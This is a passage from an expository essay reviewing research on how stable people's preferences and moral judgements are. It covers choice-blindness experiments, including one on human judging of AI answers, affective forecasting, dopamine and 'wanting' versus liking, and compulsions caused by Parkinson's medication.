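To find out whether the type of decision was responsible, they gave another 302 customers three tasks with a similar layout: the investment task, dividing money with a stranger, and dividing a food budget between ham and tomatoes. Consistency in the investment task correlated at 0.41 with consistency in sharing money and at 0.31 with consistency in buying food. The correlation between the sharing and food tasks was 0.25. Consistency in the investment task was therefore more strongly correlated with consistency in the experimental food task than with consistency in buying meat in a shop.

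### Consistency as a personal trait

Economists have used scores from such experiments to measure how well people make decisions, and have linked the scores to wealth. This makes most sense if consistency is a general trait. The missing correlation counts against that, unless the supermarket scores are too noisy to show one. They are certainly noisy, since the correlations between customers' scores in different years were only 0.11 to 0.19.

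We can roughly estimate how much this noise matters. If a single trait were behind all the scores, the correlation between the two settings should be about the square root of the product of the average correlations within each. Those averages are about 0.15 for the supermarket and 0.32 for the experimental tasks, which gives an expected correlation of about 0.2. With 1,055 participants, Chen and colleagues would easily have detected a correlation of that size, but they found one below 0.1. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

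The shared layout of the experimental tasks may also partly explain the correlations between them. About a quarter of participants tended to choose options near the middle of the screen when the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the investment task, 45% also did it when sharing money, compared with 20% of the others. A habit like this can make choices look consistent in both tasks, even if the person has no clear preference in either.

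Consistency also seems to be related to different kinds of experience in the two settings. Participants became more consistent in the second half of the investment task, while in the supermarket, more frequent shoppers had higher consistency scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several partly separate skills, as psychologists now think intelligence does. It would at least be premature to judge someone's general consistency from 22 choices about how to divide tokens.

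Some of the inconsistency in the supermarket was seasonal. Customers preferred more vegetables and less meat in spring than in autumn and winter. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because vegetables are freshest in spring and because people make resolutions at the Chinese New Year. If freshness explains the shift, people may have wanted fresh food all year. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker wanted other economists to explain such shifts this way. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* describes their view that changes in what people consume come from changes in circumstances such as prices and incomes, and that there is no need to suppose that preferences are unstable. A New Year's resolution is harder to explain this way, because a person who makes one is trying to change what they choose.

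An addiction doesn't necessarily lower someone's score. A smoker who buys the same number of packs every week, whatever the price, and spends the rest of their budget on food can satisfy GARP perfectly.

### Asking the same moral question again

Nobody objects if a person orders pasta one day and pizza the next. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that we would expect a reason from someone who called capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday. They add that if values guide people's moral judgements in a stable way, people should at least judge the same case the same way twice. Repeated moral questions are therefore a more direct test than repeated purchases of whether people have settled values.

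Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by sacrificing one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and answered again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Another 11% or so moved onto or away from the neutral midpoint. The average reversal was 3.6 points, which is more than a small adjustment around the middle. But 46% of participants reversed none of their ratings.

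The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. In an earlier project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as stable, so this level of stability doesn't seem to be limited to strange dilemmas about killing.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They held ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their characteristics to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

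They measured *response stability*, the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a case. Someone who chose the same patient in eight sessions out of ten would score 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half of the total.

When one patient clearly had the stronger claim, at least 99% of answers stayed the same. In controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues report that 10 to 18% of answers changed. In the four cases that divided participants most, 10 to 14% changed. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

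These changes don't look like careless clicks. In the second study, participants had to confirm each decision, and they went back on fewer than 2% of occasions. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds in one case, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either. One pair differed in all five characteristics, but participants gave their usual answer 99% of the time because nearly all of the differences favoured the same patient. How close the decision was for each participant mattered more. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic, and used these weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close.

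### Changes in the underlying rule

A person can change a few answers without changing how they decide. To look for changes in how someone decides, researchers fit one statistical model to the person's answers from one session and another to their answers from a different session. They then compare the models' predictions for a large set of new cases. *Model stability* is the extent to which these predictions agree.

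In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of cases, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The researchers fitted each model in the first comparison to one session, and each model in the second to all of a person's sessions. Models based on less data are less accurate, which lowers their agreement, so the gap probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than they resemble others.

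To allow for this, the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly. For each simulated participant, models from different sessions agreed on 89% of cases, so about half of the real participants' disagreement with themselves could have come from imprecise models. Boerstler and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that people change their rule between sessions. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the simulated participants never made mistakes. Models of someone who kept the same rule but sometimes misapplied it would also agree on fewer than 89% of cases.

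In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney experiment with a larger group. Among 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, between 6% and 20% of answers changed, depending on the case. Answers were most stable when seven of a patient's eight characteristics counted in their favour, and less stable when the advantages were evenly divided.

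The 20% is higher than it sounds, because response stability compares people with their own more common answer. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six to ten answers to a case would differ from their more common answer only about 34 to 38% of the time. In the least stable cases, then, participants' answers varied on average more than half as much as coin tosses would.

Keswani and colleagues also corrected model stability for chance. If two models agree on 80% of cases but would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Scores were slightly lower when more time passed between sessions, with a correlation of −0.12. If people applied a fixed rule with a constant amount of noise, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions two days apart. So people's rules seem to have drifted a little, unless their answers became noisier as they grew tired of the study.

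### A considered change of mind or noise

A changed answer isn't necessarily a defect. Someone who thinks about a dilemma for a week and changes their mind is doing what philosophers recommend. Averaging that person's answers, as one might average the readings of an unreliable scale, would be a mistake because the later answer is better than the earlier one.

Asking people a third time can help distinguish a considered change of view from wavering, since a view reached for good reasons should usually last. In the follow-up to the dilemma experiment in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 241 participants gave a third set of ratings. Those who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third as those who had not. This would make sense if they had been torn all along and answered differently on different days.

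The participants' own accounts support the same conclusion. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people made 19% of the reversals, only slightly more than their share of the group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong caution that people often don't know why their judgements change, so the real number of changes that came from thought or discussion could be higher or lower.

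The choices in the kidney experiments reveal little about why participants made them. Many of the participants who gave stable answers relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have become tired and started taking shortcuts. Either explanation would produce the same choices. Another group of 153 people often changed their answers and kept changing how much weight they gave to each characteristic. They may not have formed a settled view yet, may have judged each case separately, or may have answered partly at random.

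This matters in practice because some researchers want to train AI systems on people's moral choices. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's answers, and one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this unstable group than for the most stable one. A better model would not settle whether developers should follow a person's first answers or their last. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

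### Clear cases and close calls

Encouragingly, people in these experiments usually repeated their answers. Even in the controversial kidney cases of Boerstler and colleagues, they gave their usual answer about 86 to 90% of the time. In one of these cases, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other. If everyone had been guessing, the split would have been similar, but people would have given their usual answer only about 59% of the time. They gave it 86% of the time, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly steady opinions.

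The less encouraging reading is that people's answers repeat least where they most need to know their values. In one of the clearest cases, one patient would gain more years of life, had more dependants, could work more and was less obese than the other, and both had waited equally long. Anyone who thought any of these differences was a reason to favour a patient would choose that one. Near-perfect consistency in answers to such a case shows that people know more life is better than less, but not how they would weigh a longer life against a longer wait. Only the harder cases, where people waver, can show that.

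If two patients have almost equal claims by the standards of the person choosing, that person loses little by those standards whichever patient they pick, though the choice would still matter to the patients. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been indifferent, in which case their rule for choosing could be stable even though their answers changed.

### Attitudes to risk over twenty years

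All of these moral experiments lasted about two weeks, but researchers have followed attitudes to risk for much longer. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people, with up to 20 years between measurements. It compared 358 measures of three kinds: questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things such as drinking, and tasks in which they made risky choices, usually about money.

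For each kind, they estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for people's descriptions of themselves and 0.60 for reports of how often they did things, but only 0.25 for the choice tasks, which most resemble the bets in preference reversal experiments. One reason may be that people describing their general attitude can draw on memories of many occasions, while a choice task captures a few minutes.

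After allowing for random error, Bagaïni and colleagues found some change over the years but also long-term stability. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age. They were nearly as stable as personality traits, which suggests that people have lasting attitudes to risk, or at least lasting opinions about them.

However, the different measures hardly agreed with each other. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Someone could describe themselves as cautious and drink heavily year after year, yet take average risks in a lottery task. Poor reliability doesn't seem to be the main reason for this, since it explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed.

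Of the reported behaviours, smoking had the highest reliability, at 0.91. Bagaïni and colleagues note that such reports can reflect addiction as well as a willingness to take risks.

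## Experiments on how well people know their own preferences

Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. This might provide information that behaviour alone can't, because only the person who made a choice can introspect on it. Psychologists have tested how much this helps by setting up situations in which they know something about a choice that the person making it doesn't.

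### Reasons for choices that had other causes

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. They talked about differences between the stockings instead. When the experimenters asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

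In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to answer "Tide" when someone later asked them to name a detergent. They said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly don't observe the causes of their choices, but infer them from what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way. Outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to give the same explanations. These explanations are often correct, because the real cause of a choice is often a plausible one.

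These experiments tested whether people know what causes their preferences, so they don't show whether people know what they prefer. Someone can like Tide without knowing what brought it to mind, and nobody could have had a real preference among identical stockings. But people who want to know their values need to know roughly why they want things. In Greenberg's example, a person who goes into finance for the sake of autonomy already knows that they want money, but to understand their values they also need to know that they want it for autonomy.

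### Defending the option one rejected

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme had continued this work, although the original article was perhaps the most cited in its field. Their own method, choice blindness, tests whether people notice when someone replaces their choice with the opposite one.

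In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% were still undetected after the experiment.

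People who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been their reasons for the original choice. Others mentioned features that didn't match the photograph in their hands. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes a comparison of the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices, which found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were. A listener therefore can't tell the invented reasons by how they sound, and perhaps the speaker can't either, but the comparison doesn't show that people also invent reasons for their real choices.

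Because few people care much about a stranger's face, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied moral opinions instead in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a nine-point scale. The statements on the first page were printed on a loose slip of paper. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, exposing a version with some statements reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

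*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) used a similar trick before the 2010 Swedish election. The experimenter secretly filled in a second copy of a policy questionnaire with answers that favoured the parties the participant opposed, then stuck it over the original. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method for the 2015 presidential election in Argentina, with 56 people in Buenos Aires and about 2,500 online.

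| What the researchers altered | Share noticed or corrected at the time |
|---|---|
| Choices between faces (2005) | 13% |
| Answers about election policies, Sweden | 22% |
| Answers about general moral principles | 34% |
| Answers about election policies, Argentina, in person | 40% |
| Answers about election policies, Argentina, online | 45% |
| Answers about moral issues in the news | 49% |

People with strong opinions also missed reversals. In the moral survey, participants were more likely to notice a reversal if their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Three independent raters who read participants' defences of the reversed answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

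### Changes in later preferences

When experimenters present a rejected option as the one a person chose, the person could go along with the swap to get through the experiment without changing their preference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* by showing 40 people the same pairs of faces twice. Without a swap, participants chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time, or 44% if they hadn't noticed the swap. The experimenters randomly picked which rounds to manipulate, so the drop from 93% to 57% must be an effect of the swap. Even choices that people would normally repeat can therefore change once someone misinforms them about what they chose.

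Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, looked for longer-lasting effects. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants rated political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A week later, they rated the proposals again on paper. For 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second, the new rating was on the opposite side of the scale from the original.

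These percentages overstate the effect, since people probably accept a false answer more readily when their opinion was weak to begin with. A fairer measure counts all the altered answers, including those that participants corrected. By that measure, about 26% and 27% were on the opposite side a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers that the researchers had left alone. The trick, which took only a few minutes on a tablet, therefore reversed roughly one answer in ten that would otherwise have stayed on the same side.

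Strandberg and colleagues also asked half of the participants to explain their answers. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who explained it moved about ten points further on a 100-point scale than those who only confirmed it. But the people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, so those who still accepted them may have been easier to move. The difference therefore doesn't establish that people talk themselves into opinions by arguing for them. When the researchers counted all altered answers, explaining added about three points, which could have been chance. Talking for longer about an accepted answer made no detectable difference.

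Other researchers have found less lasting effects. According to Strandberg and colleagues, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that altered preferences for faces had disappeared after a week. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) changed people's ratings of faces by three points out of ten. Participants missed 41% of the changes, but when told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of cases.

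### Judging answers from an AI

Developers train AI systems partly on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a model learns to predict such choices. Often only one person judges each pair. Wu had 50 people each judge 20 pairs of answers in this way. After four of the choices, Wu showed each person the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps.

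Their justifications were more mixed than this figure suggests:

- In 34.5% of all swaps, the justification matched the answer the person had originally chosen, although they didn't say that anything was wrong.
- In 21%, it matched the answer they had rejected. One participant praised as "specific and accurate" an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet.
- In 35.5%, it was too vague to match either, as in "Good response. I like it".

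In about a third of cases, some trace of the original preference remained even though the person did not object. People may have been working from memory and hardly looking at the page.

The experiment suggests that a single choice reveals little about how firmly the person holds it, and that a written justification is a poor way to find out. It doesn't show that the choices recorded in real training data are wrong, because there nobody swaps the answers and the computer records each choice before anyone could be misled about it. Participants also agreed with the existing judgements of the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wu recommends measuring people's confidence, checking their choices for consistency, or having them state their criteria before they choose.

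### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

The term "choice blindness" implies that people who don't object haven't noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubted this, since people usually notice when a waiter brings the wrong dish. They ran two computer experiments, one with 41 people and colour photographs and the other with 23 people and black-and-white faces. Afterwards they explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the pairs they thought it had been used on.

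With the photographs, 10 of the 41 participants mentioned the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards. Overall, participants later identified 83% of the photograph swaps they hadn't mentioned, but 29% of the face swaps. Combining these results, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about 65% of all unmentioned swaps. The 29% figure is more relevant to the original experiment, which also used faces.

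Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary round, even when the participant said nothing. Many participants said they had thought that they pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten people who never mentioned a photograph swap admitted giving reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen.

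Participants gave reasons they knew weren't theirs, so people's explanations of their choices can mislead others. But a person who silently thinks "I picked the other one" has kept track of their choice, whatever they tell the experimenter. This is encouraging for someone trying to find out their own preferences.

Participants noticing the changes but staying silent can't easily explain all the results. In the moral survey, the researchers gave participants several chances to mention that something had seemed wrong, and this raised the share of detected reversals by only about four percentage points. Silent noticing also wouldn't explain why some of Strandberg and colleagues' participants gave the altered opinion a week later, unless they wanted to appear consistent. Grassi and colleagues suggest that many people were nearly indifferent and changed their minds when they saw the other option.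 This seems plausible for faces and for some political proposals.

### Weak opinions and firm ones

A participant who trusts the experimenter also has a good reason to accept a false answer as their own, because their mark on a form is normally better evidence of what they thought than a vague memory of ticking one of twelve boxes. Most people who corrected an answer in these surveys assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick.

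The stakes were usually low as well, since nothing happened to a participant who defended the wrong face. Grassi and colleagues describe experiments in which people were much better at noticing changes to more familiar or personal material. Children noticed about 85% of swaps between chocolate brands they knew, and people who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost every change. In their own experiment, Grassi and colleagues offered some participants better odds in a prize draw. This didn't help, but most participants were already motivated.

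People were also more likely to correct answers they had felt confident about. Strandberg and colleagues' participants rated their confidence before the trick, and the ratings averaged 70 and 77 out of 100 for answers they later corrected, compared with 56 and 58 for those they accepted. People's ratings of their general commitment were a worse guide. In the Swedish election experiment, those who called themselves politically engaged missed as many changes as everyone else.

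The election experiments also measured whether people would change their vote. In Sweden, 92% of participants accepted a false summary that put them on the other side, and the researchers concluded that 48% were open to switching. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% moved from one side to the other, and another 19% went from a clear preference to being undecided. In Argentina, none of the 56 people interviewed in person switched candidates. At the Swedish rate of 10%, five or six would have. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

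Some Argentinians said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what they really believed. In Sweden, about half of those who resisted the false summary mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. Their overall allegiance was evidently steadier than their opinions on particular policies. The allegiance may be closer to their values, and the policy opinions may have been worked out on the spot, though party loyalty can also be mere habit.

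### Predicting one's own feelings

People often decide what they want by imagining how they would feel if they got it. Wilson, who co-wrote the stockings paper, later studied these predictions with Daniel Gilbert. They found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, a tendency they called the impact bias. In a 1998 study, Gilbert, Wilson and others asked assistant professors how happy they would be after a decision about tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years. But people who had been refused tenure were not detectably less happy than those who had received it.

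One explanation is that people imagining an event forget that the rest of their life will continue around it. They also underestimate how quickly they will come to terms with a disappointment. According to *Time heals all wounds?*, memory also contributes, because extreme cases come to mind most easily. Someone wondering how a break-up would feel will probably think of their worst one.

People are better at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad. In an experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people made offers to share something and predicted how they would feel about the response. They correctly expected to be happy if the other person accepted and unhappy if not, but they overestimated how strong the feeling would be. For acceptance, they predicted an average of 6.94 and later reported 6.34. When an activity is familiar, people can also predict the strength of their feelings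 fairly accurately. In *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, people who predicted their mood while studying did not generally guess too high or too low, and their predicted and actual positive feelings had a correlation of 0.72.

Part of the impact bias may come from how researchers word their questions. Before an election, they might ask a voter how they will feel if their candidate loses, which the voter naturally takes to mean how they will feel *about the loss*. Afterwards, the researchers ask how the voter feels in general, when the voter may be thinking about something else. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* recounts that the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues argued that this mismatch produces a large part of the recorded error, and that people can accurately predict their reaction to the event itself. Wilson and Gilbert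 disputed this. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that people underestimate their feelings in some studies and predict them accurately in others, and says it is too simple to conclude that people generally get the intensity wrong.

An exaggerated prediction needn't lead to a bad choice. If someone expects one holiday to be a 9 out of 10 and another a 7, and the holidays would actually be a 7 and a 6, they still choose the better one by following their prediction. But people can choose badly when they exaggerate one option more than the other, as they might when they compare a promotion they have thought about for months with evenings at home that they take for granted. Hunger or a craving can also distort a prediction.

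Even a perfect forecast of happiness would leave some questions about values open. A professor who learned that tenure wouldn't make them happier might still want it, because they care about their research for its own sake.

### Who decides what someone's true self wants

When people's desires conflict, they often say that one desire comes from who they really are. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014 that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. For example, when a neglectful father becomes devoted, his true self seems to have emerged, whereas after the opposite change, something seems to have led him astray.

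People use their own standard of goodness when they judge what belongs to someone's true self. Given the same facts about a man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong, liberals are more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self, and conservatives are more likely to choose the belief. Newman and colleagues checked whether people were simply favouring feelings over beliefs, or the reverse, and found that they tended to attribute good behaviour to the true self whether it came from a feeling or a belief.

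Nina Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed this research in 2017. They reported that people judge their own true self in much the same way as other people's, and that the tendency appears in several cultures. They doubted that the true self, as people ordinarily imagine it, exists. Psychologists could accept the experiments without sharing that doubt, since a bias in how people look for a true self doesn't prove that there isn't one.

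The finding suggests that smokers can't learn much by asking friends whether their real desire is to smoke or to quit. A friend who disapproves of smoking will probably name the wish to quit, whatever the smoker is like. The smoker's own answer has a similar bias, but that bias is informative, because smokers who insist that their real self wants to quit at least reveal which of the two desires they approve of.

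## Clinical and field evidence on altered wanting

Disapproving of a craving rarely makes it go away. People learn what to pursue largely from what has rewarded them before, whether or not they approve of what they come to want. Some medicines change how strongly people want things, and some companies build products that exploit this learning. In both cases, researchers can watch a desire grow or fade while the person's upbringing, friends and opinions stay much the same.

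### How the brain learns what to pursue

The leading account of this learning also has a long history in computer science, where it goes by the name of temporal-difference learning. The learner forecasts how much reward will follow from each situation, or state. Researchers call this forecast the "value" of the state, but it is only a prediction of reward, not one of the person's values. After each step, the learner compares the forecast with what happened:

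prediction error = reward + discount × value of next state − value of current state

The discount is a number slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things are going better than forecast, so the learner raises the forecast for the state it has just left.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a sip of juice worth 10 units, and the discount is 0.9. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10. If the monkey corrects half of each error, the value of the light rises to 5, then 7.5, and eventually about 10. From then on the juice produces no error, because 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. But the light still comes without warning, so it produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the juice does not arrive after the light, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.

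Brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave very much like this. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, summarises the findings that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out in 1997. An unexpected reward produces a burst of activity in these cells. After learning, the burst comes at the signal instead, and the reward produces none. When an expected reward doesn't arrive, activity dips below its usual level. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, when a reward is late, activity dips at the moment it was due, and a burst follows when it comes. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the activity of monkeys' dopamine cells closely followed the calculated errors.

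The formula does not include whether the learner is glad to have learned. Someone who smokes after every meal learns to expect a reward when they finish eating, and keeps expecting it for some time after they decide to quit.

Addictive drugs also raise dopamine directly. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish suggested that they therefore produce a positive prediction error every time, however well the user predicts their effect, so the predicted reward keeps rising. This would explain why drugs crowd out other rewards, but a 2007 experiment with rats counted against it. Once the rats had learned that one signal predicted cocaine, they learned little about a second signal presented with the first. The same happens with ordinary rewards, but if cocaine always seemed better than expected, the rats should have learned about the second signal too.

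### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure, and many neuroscientists believed it for years afterwards. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, tested it in rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that Berridge expected rats to enjoy sugar less when their dopamine was blocked, but their expressions did not change. Even rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas responded normally to a sweet solution placed in their mouths, although they never ate or drank voluntarily. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without appearing to like it more.

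Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" rather than liking. They use quotation marks to distinguish the pull of a reward or its signals from a considered desire, which people also call wanting. A smoker can have a considered desire to quit while "wanting" a cigarette.

Wanting also depends on more than past learning. In an experiment published in 2013, rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they avoided it. Researchers then gave them injections that made their bodies crave salt, a craving they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since the injections. If they had relied only on what they had learned to expect from the lever, they would have had to taste the salty water again before approaching it.

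Rats can come to want something painful. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever rats came across a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

The evidence in humans is less dramatic but points the same way:

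- People who take drugs that suppress dopamine report wanting rewards less, but liking them as much as before.
- Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes normally, even if they have become apathetic about getting them.
- Cocaine users in one experiment could press a button for a very low dose or another for salt water. They said that both buttons gave them nothing and that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.
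- In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

The cocaine users were wrong about both their own behaviour and its cause, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what they want by introspection. The last result shows that addicts don't necessarily stop enjoying their drug. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to the drug and the cues that signal it, so they come to want the drug out of proportion to how much they like it. This sensitization can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

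Other researchers, including George Koob, put more weight on withdrawal and distress. The disagreement affects how we should interpret an addict's choices. Someone who takes a drug to escape misery has an understandable aim and achieves it, at least briefly, whereas someone whose wanting no longer depends on pleasure or relief is pursuing something that does much less for them. Distress drives some drug use, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cocaine causes fairly mild withdrawal, and flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving on a long flight until the plane is about to land, despite going hours without nicotine.

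People can value things they don't enjoy, so it would be wrong to conclude that liking reveals their values and wanting doesn't. A person may get no pleasure from visiting a dying friend and still care more about those visits than about anything else they do that month.

### Compulsions under Parkinson's drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* explains that this surprised doctors because people with Parkinson's have a reputation for being cautious, punctual and uninterested in novelty.

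Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The rate was 52% among those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12% among those who never had. Few patients had never taken an agonist, so the 12% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 5% to 30%. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more of these disorders.

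Estimates of how many Parkinson's patients have a compulsion at a given time depend a good deal on how researchers ask. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports these disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients in Spain, compared with 1.6% of 179 people there without the disease. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients had at least one impulse control behaviour. Binge eating affected 23.2% of them, compulsive shopping 15.1%, hypersexuality 11.7% and pathological gambling 4.2%. The survey also counted excessive devotion to hobbies, which partly explains the higher total.

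None of these researchers assigned patients to drugs at random, so patients who took agonists may already have differed from the others. But the compulsions in Corvol and colleagues' study gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the agonist, which is hard to explain unless the drug helped cause them.

In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues followed 78 patients with compulsions for an average of more than four years, and 54% still had them at the end. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence, because doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19% of these patients and to cut the dose by more than half in another 13%. Stopping can make movement harder, because the drugs also help patients move. After changes in treatment, 22% of the patients with compulsions had more difficulty starting movements,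 compared with 9% of those without. *Parkinson’s Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that some patients resist stopping and that some have withdrawal symptoms when they do.

Patients often work out that their medication has changed their behaviour. In Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues' *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2025), 24 of 43 Swedish patients said they had noticed the connection themselves. They did better than the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them, though about half of the patients had heard about the risk from staff. Only about half told their doctors or nurses about the problem.

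A careful man who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist, and stops when he comes off it, has good reason to think that gambling was never one of his values. He can compare himself with and without the drug, which few people with a strong desire can do. The comparison is imperfect because the disease had already lowered his dopamine before he took the drug, and some of his caution may have been a symptom. Patients have also discovered a passion for painting on these drugs. A patient who is glad of that passion needn't give it up just because it has the same cause as another patient's gambling.

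### A drug that weakens a craving

GLP-1 drugs do roughly the opposite. They imitate a gut hormone, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Some of these patients noticed that they had also lost interest in alcohol, and researchers have since tested this in randomized trials.

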